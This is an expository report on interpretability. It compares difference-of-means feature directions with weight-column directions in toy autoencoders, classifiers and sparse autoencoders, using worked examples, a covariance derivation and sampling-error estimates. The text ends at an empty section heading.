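# Do difference-of-means directions and weight-column directions pick out the same features in a neural network?

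## Two ways to find the direction of a feature

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, from the list before it. In a large language model, an activation contains thousands of numbers, and any single number may mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside networks, search activations for properties of the input, such as that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. A property that the network represents is called a feature.

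Researchers mostly think of a feature as a direction. An activation of *m* numbers is a point in *m*-dimensional space, and they expect the point to move in one fixed direction when the feature is present. Two methods of finding that direction are widely used. One subtracts the average activation over inputs without the feature from the average over inputs with it. The other takes the direction from a matrix of weights, the numbers that a network learns in training and then applies unchanged to every input. Papers call either result "the feature direction". Determining whether the two directions are the same requires both algebra and measurement.

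### Activations as sums of directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea in the form that most later work uses. Each feature has a value *f*, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction *w*. The activation *h* is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its value:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from their values to the activation has to be this simple.

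Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers and represents three features: the text is in French, it mentions a dog, and it is a question. Their directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. French is (1, 0), dog is (−0.5, 0.87) and question is (−0.5, −0.87). A French statement that doesn't mention a dog has the activation (1, 0), and one that does has (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the French and dog directions.

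Three features share two dimensions here. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, measures the overlap. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Any two arrows in the example have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Overlap causes interference. Suppose a later layer estimates "dog" by projecting the activation onto the dog arrow. A French text without a dog then gives a reading of −0.5 instead of 0. Setting negative readings to zero corrects this, and Shi and colleagues show that recovery is then exact whenever only one of the three features is present. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows add up to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that activation from the activation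 of a text with none of them.

Real layers have room for far more directions. Elhage and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two estimates of one feature would therefore be far above chance, even though the two directions would be more than 70 degrees apart.

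### Subtracting averages

Computing the difference of means requires activations and labels but no training. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, defines it as μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation over the statements labeled "true" and μ⁻ is the mean over the rest.

We can calculate the difference of means by hand for the toy layer, using four statements: one in French, one in French about a dog, one in English, and one in English about a dog. The French activations are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which average (0.75, 0.43). The English activations are (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), which average (−0.25, 0.43). The difference between the averages is (1, 0), exactly the French arrow. The dog's contribution cancels because dogs appear equally often in the French and English statements.

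Some researchers subtract the average over *all* inputs instead of the average over inputs without the feature. This shortens the result but doesn't change its direction. If a share *q* of the inputs has the feature, the overall average is *q*μ⁺ + (1 − *q*)μ⁻, and subtracting it from μ⁺ leaves (1 − *q*)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Work on image classifiers, where an input belongs to one of many classes, usually subtracts the overall average. Its results are comparable with the others because the direction is the same.

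### Reading a column

The second method reads a feature's direction directly from the weights, so this step needs no labelled inputs. We still need a way to tell which column belongs to which feature. How hard this is depends on the matrix, and "weight column" can refer to three rather different objects.

The simplest is a column of a small autoencoder, a network whose only task is to squeeze its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Elhage and colleagues feed theirs a list of made-up feature values, in one case 20 of them. The encoder multiplies the list by a matrix *W* to get a hidden layer of 5 numbers, so *h* = *Wx*, and the autoencoder rebuilds the list with the same matrix transposed, a bias and a step that sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying a matrix by a list means adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the list. Column 7 is therefore the direction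 of feature 7 by construction, and there is nothing to match up. Elhage and colleagues give the avoidance of any ambiguity about which direction belongs to a feature as one reason for reusing the matrix in the decoder. (Training can also leave a column close to zero, in which case the network has simply dropped that feature and there is no direction to find.)

The inputs can also come from real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) train the same kind of autoencoder on Wikipedia passages. Each of 10,000 frequent words has its own input, which is 1 if the word occurs in the passage and 0 otherwise. The directions are still known exactly, but the features now occur together as words do in real text.

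A classifier's last layer holds a different sort of vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the standard design, in which the layer stores one weight vector for each class. The score of a class is the product of its vector with the activation, plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Matching is again trivial, since each vector comes with its class. But the network uses a class vector only to compute a score from an activation that earlier layers have built, and never adds the vector to that activation. Papyan and colleagues call class averages and class vectors "mathematically quite different objects", so any agreement between them would have to come from training.

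For the middle layers of a language model neither option is available, because nobody knows the features in advance. Researchers then train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set it up as follows. An activation *x* goes into an encoder with many units, or latents, and a penalty in training keeps most of them at zero for any one input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

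*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, *z* is how strongly a latent fires and *d* is that latent's column in the decoder matrix. Bricken and colleagues define the feature directions as these columns. The formula looks just like the sum that Elhage and colleagues wrote down, but its status is different. Their small autoencoder really does build its hidden layer out of its columns. A sparse autoencoder's columns are a guess, by another network, at what the first network's activations consist of.

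In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use one symbol for the unknown "ground truth" features of the language model and another for the learned ones, and hope for a learned vector close to each true one. Shi and colleagues similarly speak of "candidate estimates". The researcher even chooses the number of columns. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons.

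Matching a latent to a feature takes effort in a language model, and it requires data. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) looks for the latent behind an instruction such as "answer in JSON" (a data format) by running a language model on prompts with and without the instruction. Xie lists the latents that fire most strongly at the last token of each prompt and discards those that rank high both with and without the instruction. This removes two latents for general programming, and three remain whose descriptions mention JSON. So the weight-column method needs only weights in principle, but for a language model it also needs contrasting prompts much like those used to compute a difference of means.

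Whether the weight vectors are columns or rows depends on the order in which the author multiplies. Papyan and colleagues write the last layer with one class per row, while *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) writes it with one class per column. Bricken and colleagues use decoder columns, while *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses decoder rows. This report uses "column" for both.

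A linear probe is a classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. Its coefficients are also called a "weight vector", but they are not weights of the network under study. They also differ from a difference of means, although *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) computes both from the same labelled activations and treats them as rival estimators. The two can differ widely, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to read it.

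### Why it matters whether they agree

Both kinds of direction can be used for steering, which means pushing a model towards some behaviour while it runs. Steering adds α*v* to an activation, where *v* is a direction and α a strength. In Xie's formula, *v* can be either a difference of means or a decoder column. Bajwa and Poesio use one direction both to detect a behaviour such as deception and to steer it. If the two methods give different directions labelled "deception", a successful test of one is weak evidence about the other.

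Researchers also use difference-of-means directions to evaluate weight-column directions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) computes a set of directions from labelled concepts and compares sparse autoencoders with it. As Shi and colleagues describe the method, each direction is the average activation for one value of an attribute minus the overall average. A low score alone does not show whether the sparse autoencoder missed the network's features or the averages were the wrong standard.

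### Four premises

The case for expecting agreement rests on four premises:

1. Activations are sums of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value.
2. All other features are equally common in the two groups of inputs.
3. The label marks exactly the feature in question.
4. The column is the direction that the network itself uses for that feature.

If all the premises hold, the subtraction cancels every direction except one, as it did for the four French and English statements. A few lines of algebra show this in general. How often the premises hold is open to dispute, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

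The linear representation hypothesis is that activations are sums of directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, and a substantial fraction of the work it classifies assumes the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering. The survey distinguishes a strong version, on which *all* features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several language models place around a circle. The weak version is consistent with these counterexamples, but evidence that one feature is a direction in one model does not show that other features are, or that the same feature is a direction in other models. A difference of means cannot settle the question, because subtracting the mean activation for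 the other six days from the mean for Monday gives a vector whether or not the network has a separate "Monday" direction.

Ordinary text seems least likely to meet the requirement that other features be equally common. In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and "December" often occurs with "Christmas". In the toy layer, if the French statements in the sample all mention a dog and the English ones never do, the difference of means is (0.5, 0.87), which has a cosine of only 0.5 with the French arrow.

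Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing their inputs. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio take 306 true statements, cut off the last five words of each and present it twice, once after an instruction that makes the assistant honest and once after one that makes it deceptive. They record activations only over the words of the statement, which are identical in both versions, so the difference in means cancels out the topic. Their pairs for high-stakes situations are less closely matched. One pairs a request for help designing a park with a request to assess whether a dam will fail, and these differ in much besides the stakes.

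Even in a perfectly balanced sample, a researcher's labels may not match the feature the network represents. *The Geometry of Truth* suggests that some models may represent "close association", such as the link between "Beijing" and "China", where a researcher has labelled truth. Association and truth nearly coincide in simple statements about cities, but they differ when the statement contains "not". Lee and colleagues describe a clearer case, from a network that learned to continue games of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes identified the colour of the pieces from the activations with 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. A difference of means on the colour labels would have mixed "mine" with "yours" in both groups, so the feature the network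 represents would have largely cancelled out.

Whether the premise holds for the column depends on which of the three objects the column is. In a small autoencoder, the premise is true by construction. In a classifier's last layer it is doubtful, because the class vector reads from the activation and does not build it. With a sparse autoencoder, it depends on how good the estimate is, and perhaps also on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues leave that question open, although they take the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign that networks are composed of features. If features are only a description, the network has no direction of its own for a column to match, and a cosine between a column and a difference of means compares two descriptions.

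## When the two directions must agree

All four premises hold by construction in the small autoencoders that Elhage and colleagues trained. The hidden layer is a sum of columns, the features vary independently, and an experimenter can take each label directly from the numbers that generated the input. It follows algebraically that each difference of means matches its column exactly, and any discrepancy in practice comes only from the limited sample size.

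### The autoencoder and its data

Elhage and colleagues generate their inputs at random. Each feature value is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. With *f* for the whole list of feature values, the autoencoder computes

*h* = *Wf*

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

where *W*ᵀ is the transposed matrix, *b* is the bias and ReLU is the step that sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the output, weighted by each feature's importance. In the model with 20 features and 5 hidden numbers, each feature counts 0.7 times as much as the one before it.

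Without the ReLU, training makes the autoencoder store only the five most important features, however sparse the data. Adding the ReLU makes it store more than five when the features are sparse, in overlapping columns. But the ReLU acts after *h*, and the column and the difference of means are both directions in the hidden layer, where the activation equals *Wf* for every input, whatever training did to *W*. The result below therefore also holds for a matrix of random numbers, so a cosine of 1 in such a model is no evidence that training organised the features well.

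A ReLU on the hidden layer itself can make the two directions differ. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) includes one in the general form of its toy classifier, but not in its main experiments. If we set negative hidden numbers to zero in the example of the four statements about French and dogs, the activation for a dog statement in English changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and the other three activations stay the same. The difference of means for "dog" becomes (−0.25, 0.87), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the dog column. The features are still perfectly balanced, so the small error comes entirely from the activation no longer being a sum of columns.

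### From a subtraction to a covariance

Let *y* be a label that is 1 or 0, and let *q* be the share of inputs with *y* = 1. As before, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two groups. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since *h* is a vector, its covariance with *y* has one entry for each hidden number.

The average of *h* times *y* is *q*μ⁺, because inputs with *y* = 0 contribute nothing. The average of *h* is *q*μ⁺ + (1 − *q*)μ⁻, and the average of *y* is *q*. Therefore

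Cov(*h*, *y*) = *q*μ⁺ − *q*[*q*μ⁺ + (1 − *q*)μ⁻] = *q*(1 − *q*)(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The variance of *y* is *q* − *q*², which is also *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing gives

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Cov(*h*, *y*) / Var(*y*).

The identity holds for any layer of any network and any binary label, including a label that corresponds to nothing in the network. Nothing so far depends on the autoencoder.

The next step uses *h* = *Wf*. Since *W* is the same for every input, Cov(*h*, *y*) = *W* Cov(*f*, *y*). Suppose that the features are binary and that the label is feature *i* itself. Let *C* be the matrix of covariances between features, with the variances on its diagonal, and let *e*ᵢ be a list with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying *C* by *e*ᵢ selects column *i* of *C*, which contains the covariance of every feature with feature *i*. So

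μ⁺ − μ⁻ = *WCe*ᵢ / *C*ᵢᵢ = *w*ᵢ + the sum over all other features *j* of (*C*ⱼᵢ / *C*ᵢᵢ)*w*ⱼ.

If the features are independent, every *C*ⱼᵢ in the sum is zero, so the difference of means equals *w*ᵢ in both length and direction. If features tend to occur together, their terms stay in the sum. The formula doesn't include the bias, the importance weights, or the angles between the columns.

Elhage and colleagues use graded features rather than binary ones. If the label records whether feature *i* is active, the feature's average value is ½ among the positives and 0 among the negatives. The other features still cancel, so the difference of means is ½*w*ᵢ, which points in the same direction as *w*ᵢ. If only values above 0.5 count as positive, the difference at 90% sparsity is about 0.74*w*ᵢ, and its cosine with *w*ᵢ is still exactly 1.

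Random labelling errors also leave the direction unchanged. Suppose a binary feature is present in 5% of inputs and an annotator mislabels 10% of inputs at random. Only 32% of the inputs labelled positive then have the feature, compared with 0.6% of those labelled negative, and the difference of means shrinks to 0.32*w*ᵢ. The premise that the label marks exactly the right feature is therefore stricter than necessary. Errors change the direction only if they depend on other features, as they would if the annotator tended to mistake Italian for French and the layer also represented Italian.

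The length is also worth keeping because it can show that training has dropped a feature. The column for such a feature is close to zero, and so is the difference of means, apart from sampling noise. If software rescales every vector to length 1, that noise will look like a real feature direction.

### Five features in two dimensions

It may seem that columns must be nearly perpendicular for the subtraction to isolate one of them. A model with five features and only two hidden numbers shows otherwise. At 90% sparsity, Elhage and colleagues found that training spreads the five columns out as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon with columns of length 1, they are

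*w*₁ = (1, 0)

*w*₂ = (0.31, 0.95)

*w*₃ = (−0.81, 0.59)

*w*₄ = (−0.81, −0.59)

*w*₅ = (0.31, −0.95).

Neighbouring columns have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring pairs have a cosine of −0.81. The squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different columns add up to 7.5. Shi and colleagues show that this is the smallest total possible for five unit columns in a plane, so heavy overlap is unavoidable here.

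Suppose the features are binary and independent, and each is present in 10% of inputs. When feature 1 is present, the average activation is *w*₁ plus a tenth of each of the other columns. The five columns of a regular pentagon add up to zero, so the other four add up to −*w*₁, and the average is (0.9, 0). When feature 1 is absent, the average is (−0.1, 0). The difference between the two averages is (1, 0), which is *w*₁.

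The pentagon's symmetry puts both averages on the line through *w*₁, but their difference can still equal *w*₁ when they lie off that line. If feature 2 is instead present in half of all inputs, the averages become (1.02, 0.38) with feature 1 and (0.02, 0.38) without it. The first average now points 20 degrees away from *w*₁, but the difference is still (1, 0) because feature 2 shifts both averages by the same amount.

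Overlap between columns still interferes with reading a single input, because projecting an activation onto a column involves dot products between columns. These are the entries of *W*ᵀ*W*, the matrix the decoder uses. The formula for the difference of means contains *W* only once, so it involves no dot products between columns.

Shi and colleagues consider an even more constrained case, in which two independent binary features share one dimension. The columns are 1 and −1, so *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, and no linear readout of *h* can explain more than half the variance of either feature. The differences of means are still exactly 1 and −1. So a direction can be exactly what a feature adds to the layer and still be a poor way to read that feature from the layer.

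### How many examples it takes

Independent features are usually slightly correlated in a finite sample. For example, dogs might appear in four of 50 French texts when the expected number is two or three. The covariance formula still holds if *C* is the covariance within the sample, but the terms for the other columns no longer vanish, and these terms are the sampling error.

In a simple example, a layer represents 100 independent binary features, each present in 5% of inputs. Their weight columns have length 1, and the layer is wide enough for the columns to be almost perpendicular. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, notes that the cosines between random columns shrink in proportion to 1/√*D* in a layer of *D* numbers, so this is a mild requirement for random columns. A sample of 1,000 inputs will contain about 50 positives and 950 negatives for any one feature.

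For each other feature *j*, the estimate contains an unwanted multiple of *w*ⱼ. The multiple is the share of positives that have feature *j* minus the share of negatives that have it. It is zero on average, with variance

0.05 × 0.95 × (1/50 + 1/950) = 0.001.

There are 99 such terms. As the columns are almost perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to about 0.099. The estimate is then *w*ᵢ, with squared length 1, plus noise at right angles to it with squared length 0.099. Its cosine with the column is about

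1 / √(1 + 0.099) ≈ 0.95.

A sample of only 100 inputs has 5 positives and 95 negatives. The variance of each of the 99 terms rises to 0.01, so the variances add up to 0.99 and the expected cosine falls to 1/√1.99, or about 0.71. The estimate is about 45 degrees off, even though every premise holds.

| Positives | Negatives | Squared length of the noise | Cosine with the column | Cosine between two independent estimates |
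|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.099 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.094 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 4,750 | 0.020 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The cosine depends on the number of positives relative to the number of features active at once, which is about five here. Extra negatives scarcely help once they outnumber the positives. With the graded features of Elhage and colleagues, the first two cosines drop a little further, to 0.65 and 0.94, because the smaller feature values halve the signal but reduce the noise by less than half. Overlap between columns doesn't lower the cosines, because any noise along *w*ᵢ changes the length of the estimate but not its direction.

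The third row of the table is relevant to "concept activation vectors", which are common in work on image classifiers. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from randomly chosen images, and one way to compute it is as a difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of such vectors falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text and tables support this. But their analysis keeps the concept examples fixed, and those are scarce. A concept in Broden, a widely used annotated image set, has about 50 on average. Runs that use the same 50 concept examples with new random examples can agree almost perfectly while sharing the error introduced by those 50. In the toy calculation, that error alone limits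 the cosine to 0.96.

Redrawing both groups gives a fairer test. If two estimates from separate samples of the same size have a cosine of *c*, each has a cosine of roughly √*c* with the direction that an unlimited sample would give. The last two columns of the table are related in this way. The test doesn't require knowing the true column.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, applies the same reasoning to language models. Varshney splits a sample with *n* examples per class into halves, computes a difference of means from each half, and derives the expected cosine between the two as

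1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*d*.

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and ρ is the distance between the class means, divided by the typical spread of a single activation value within a class. The formula's predictions were within 0.0015 of the simulated values in all eleven settings Varshney tried. Varshney also compared 256 harmful prompts with 256 harmless ones at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The directions computed from the two halves of the data had cosines of 0.979 to 0.994 with each other, within 0.0008 of the predicted values.

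Sampling error was therefore small in that experiment, with 128 prompts per class in each half. The class means were also much further apart than in the toy calculation. Their squared distance was 0.7 to 2.4 times the total variance within a class, depending on the layer, compared with 0.2 for a single toy feature. This may be partly because the harmful and harmless prompts came from two different datasets, so other differences between the datasets, such as style, would add to the distance. Close agreement between the halves shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it points along the column of one feature, since a mixture of several features would be just as stable.

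### Derived rather than measured

No published study appears to report the cosine between a difference of means and the matching column in a toy autoencoder, so the agreement described here rests on derivation. This matters little in the ideal case, where the agreement is an identity and an experiment that failed to show it would point to a mistake in the code. Simulating the sampling error would be more informative, because the figures given for it are approximations.

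Two studies come close to testing whether the two directions agree. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) replicates the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues and finds 16 or 17 features represented in five dimensions, with an average absolute cosine of 0.33 between their columns. It then compares detecting a feature from only the signs of the hidden numbers with detecting it by projecting the activation onto the feature's own column. The sign method detects 88 to 100% of the represented features and matches projection in every configuration, but this does not show how close any class average is to a column.

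Stevinson and colleagues report cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 in their toy classifier between the input changes that an attack algorithm finds and the changes that their theory predicts from the encoder's columns. They treat these columns as the feature directions from the start and don't check them against class averages.

Their task also uses a kind of label that the derivation above doesn't cover. The inputs fall into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. This label depends on every feature, because a class can have the largest sum either when its own sum is high or when the others are low. If the classes are statistically alike, the total over all groups has the same average whichever class is correct, so the correct class's average surplus equals the combined average shortfall of the others. The difference of means is therefore proportional to the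 class's column minus the average of all the class columns, provided the features within each class share a column.

If the class columns are spread evenly around a circle, their average is zero and the two directions still match exactly. But the networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained with as many hidden dimensions as classes learned perpendicular columns. If those columns are equally long, the cosine between the two directions for *k* classes is √(1 − 1/*k*), or 0.93 for seven classes. More data would not raise it, even though the input features are independent and every label is correct.

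## When features occur together

In ordinary text, the assumption that all other features are equally common in the two groups is false. Suppose "December" appears in 60% of the passages that mention Christmas and in 10% of those that don't. The average for the Christmas passages contains 0.6 times the December column and the other average contains 0.1 times it, so their difference contains 0.5 times it. In the covariance formula, each feature that occurs alongside the target feature likewise contributes its column, multiplied by how much more often it occurs with the target than without it. With a larger sample, we can estimate these contributions more precisely, but they don't go away.

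### How far companions turn the estimate

If two binary features have equal variance, the multiplier is simply their correlation. Take one companion with a correlation of 0.5, and let both columns have length 1 and be perpendicular. The difference of means is *w*ᵢ + 0.5*w*ⱼ, and its cosine with *w*ᵢ is

1 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 0.89.

Many weakly correlated features can lower the cosine more than one strongly correlated feature. Suppose fifty features each have a correlation of 0.2 with feature *i*, and are independent of one another once we know whether feature *i* is present. Each adds a perpendicular piece with a squared length of 0.04 to the estimate, for a total of 2. The cosine therefore falls to 1/√3, or 0.58, and two thirds of the estimate's squared length comes from other features. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, 0.58 is still far above chance, so a researcher could easily take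 it as confirmation that the two methods agree.

The difference-of-means estimate for a rare feature can contain much of another feature's column even when the two features are only weakly correlated. Suppose "Beatles" occurs in 0.5% of passages, and "album" occurs in 80% of those passages and 10% of the rest. The correlation between the two words is only 0.16. But the estimate for "Beatles" contains 0.7 of the album column, so its cosine with the Beatles column is 0.82 if the two columns are perpendicular and equally long. The estimate for "album" contains only 0.04 of the Beatles column.

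### Months in a circle

These examples assume perpendicular columns. Prieto and colleagues' bag-of-words autoencoder shows where training puts the columns when the inputs are correlated. They trained it on the occurrences of 10,000 words in 1.6 million passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each passage consists of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

In a model with 1,000 hidden numbers, the columns for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues identified this circle using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The same analysis gives the same circle when applied to the month words in the passages themselves, so the arrangement of the columns comes from the pattern of co-occurrence. No two month columns are perpendicular, yet a linear decoder, which has no ReLU to remove interference,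 recovers 98% of the variance in the month inputs.

Some interference helps this autoencoder, whereas in the toy models with independent features it is noise that the ReLU has to remove. When the input contains only "Christmas", the autoencoder returns about 0.2 for that word instead of 1. "December" and "Day" raise the output when they are also present. In 81% of the validation passages that contain "Christmas", the other words bring the reconstruction of "Christmas" closer to 1. The contributions of the twelve months nearly cancel one another, so a passage that lists every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas". If related words occur without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the output.

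"Beatles" depends even more on its context. The autoencoder recovers over half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames in ordinary passages, but almost none when one of these words is the only input. The other words improve the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contain it.

How strongly the columns reflect co-occurrence depends on the width of the layer. At a width of 200, they form clear clusters of verbs, names, sports and so on. The clusters weaken as the width grows to 800, but return if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the total squared weight each arrangement needs. Giving each of *d* words its own column of length about 1 takes about *d*, whereas keeping only the *m* strongest patterns of co-occurrence takes *m*. As the layer widens, the columns for frequent words are the first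 to stop following the shared patterns. The month columns become nearly perpendicular to one another while those for the rarer Roman numerals still lie in order.

One model can use both linear and non-linear superposition. At a threshold of 0.5 on the recovery score, a model with 800 hidden numbers stores the 522 most frequent words in what Prieto and colleagues call linear superposition, meaning that their columns overlap but a linear decoder can recover them. Another 4,073 words are in non-linear superposition, where recovery needs the ReLU. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably miss the threshold either way. Poorly recovered words still fall into sensible clusters, so a column that lies near those of related words is weak evidence that the layer stores the word well.

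A circle can form even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, on data in which no two numbers are correlated, and its number representations still formed a circle. That network stores the sine and cosine of an angle because it calculates with them. Shi and colleagues regard the origin of the circles in language models as contested.

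Prieto and colleagues measured the columns and the co-occurrences but didn't compute a difference of means for any word. The claims below about the angle between the two kinds of direction are derived from the covariance formula.

### When the columns move too

In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features get perpendicular columns if the layer has room. With less room, training places their columns side by side, and with even less it merges them into one. The experiments use pairs of features that are always active together, but with independent strengths. Labeling inputs by the presence of either feature therefore gives the same labels, and the difference of means lies halfway between the two columns. Its cosine with each column is 0.71 if they are perpendicular. Three such pairs in two dimensions form a regular hexagon, where the columns in a pair are 60 degrees apart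 and the cosine is 0.87. Once the columns have merged, the cosine is 1. The two methods therefore agree more closely as the layer separates the features less.

Features that rarely occur together tend to get opposite columns. The multiplier and the cosine between the columns are then both negative, so the companion's contribution points along *w*ᵢ and lengthens the estimate without changing its direction.

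Stevinson and colleagues measured how strongly correlations between inputs determine the arrangement of the class columns. They trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared the cosines between columns across runs. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between runs was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 when the inputs were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. The co-occurrences that contaminate a difference of means therefore also affect the columns it is expected to match.

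For a single companion, this softens the disagreement. If the correlation is 0.5 and the columns also have a cosine of 0.5, the estimate *w*ᵢ + 0.5*w*ⱼ has a dot product of 1.25 with *w*ᵢ and a length of √1.75. The cosine is about 0.94, compared with 0.89 for perpendicular columns. With many companions the benefit is less reliable:

| Companions | Correlation with the feature | Cosine between any two columns | Cosine of the difference of means with the column |
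|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

In the fourth row, the companions' directions partly align with feature *i*'s direction, which brings the difference of means closer to that direction. But they also partly align with one another, so their contributions reinforce each other, and this almost exactly cancels the benefit. The difference of means then points largely towards the middle of the cluster, as it would for any other feature in it.

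### The best linear autoencoder

For an autoencoder without the ReLU, we can derive the relation between the two directions exactly. Prieto and colleagues note that the best such model, with the same matrix in encoder and decoder, projects its input onto the top *m* principal components. Let *u*ₖ be the *k*-th component, a list with one entry per word, and λₖ the variance of the data along it. If we line up the hidden layer's axes with the components, the column for word *i* is

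*w*ᵢ = (*u*₁ᵢ, *u*₂ᵢ, …, *u*ₘᵢ).

The difference of means is *WCe*ᵢ / *C*ᵢᵢ. Multiplying the covariance matrix *C* by one of its own principal components only rescales that component, by λₖ. Therefore

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (λ₁*u*₁ᵢ, λ₂*u*₂ᵢ, …, λₘ*u*ₘᵢ) / *C*ᵢᵢ.

The difference of means is the weight column with its component along each principal direction multiplied by the variance in that direction. This exaggerates the broad themes a word shares with many others, such as the season, and plays down what distinguishes the word from its neighbours.

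Strong correlation doesn't always turn the vector, however. Suppose a layer of two numbers stores the twelve months symmetrically around a circle. The two components have equal variance, so stretching doesn't change the vector's direction and the cosine is exactly 1. A layer of four numbers adds a pair of components that go through two cycles a year. If their variance is a quarter of the first pair's, the cosine drops to 0.86 for every month.

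The result depends on the shared matrix. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that a linear autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder matrices learns only the space spanned by the top components. Its encoder can skew the hidden layer in any invertible way, which alters angles, as long as its decoder reverses the change. A penalty on squared weights prevents this skewing.

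The general covariance formula still holds with a ReLU in the decoder, but the columns need not follow the principal components. Prieto and colleagues trained such a model on twelve artificial features with circular correlations. It matched the linear solution when the layer had up to five numbers. With six to ten numbers, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, the columns were perpendicular. At that width, nothing reduces the effect of the correlations on the difference of means.

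### Entangled directions in trained networks

In a trained image classifier the true columns are unknown, but the effects of mixing are visible. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. They computed concept vectors with a least-squares fit, which for two-valued labels gives exactly half the difference of means. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had vectors pointing in similar directions. When they added the "necktie" vector to the internal representation of an image generator, the face gained a necktie but also a moustache and glasses.

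Similar vectors alone wouldn't prove contamination, because training may have placed the underlying directions close together. A controlled experiment by Erogullari and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They added an artificial timestamp to some images, and a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp but only 10% of the others. By the covariance formula, if the layer stored both marks additively, the timestamp vector should contain 0.4 times the box direction. Heat maps for that vector highlighted both marks. Subtracting the vector to stop the classifier from relying on the timestamp also sharply reduced its accuracy on clean images.

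In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference of means between a language model's unsafe and safe responses. They found that it contained components related to refusal, and that removing them changed the model's behaviour. Such mixing can also complicate interpretation, because when concept vectors are entangled, a test of the network's sensitivity to one concept can also pick up its sensitivity to related ones (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024).

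### Matched pairs and balanced groups

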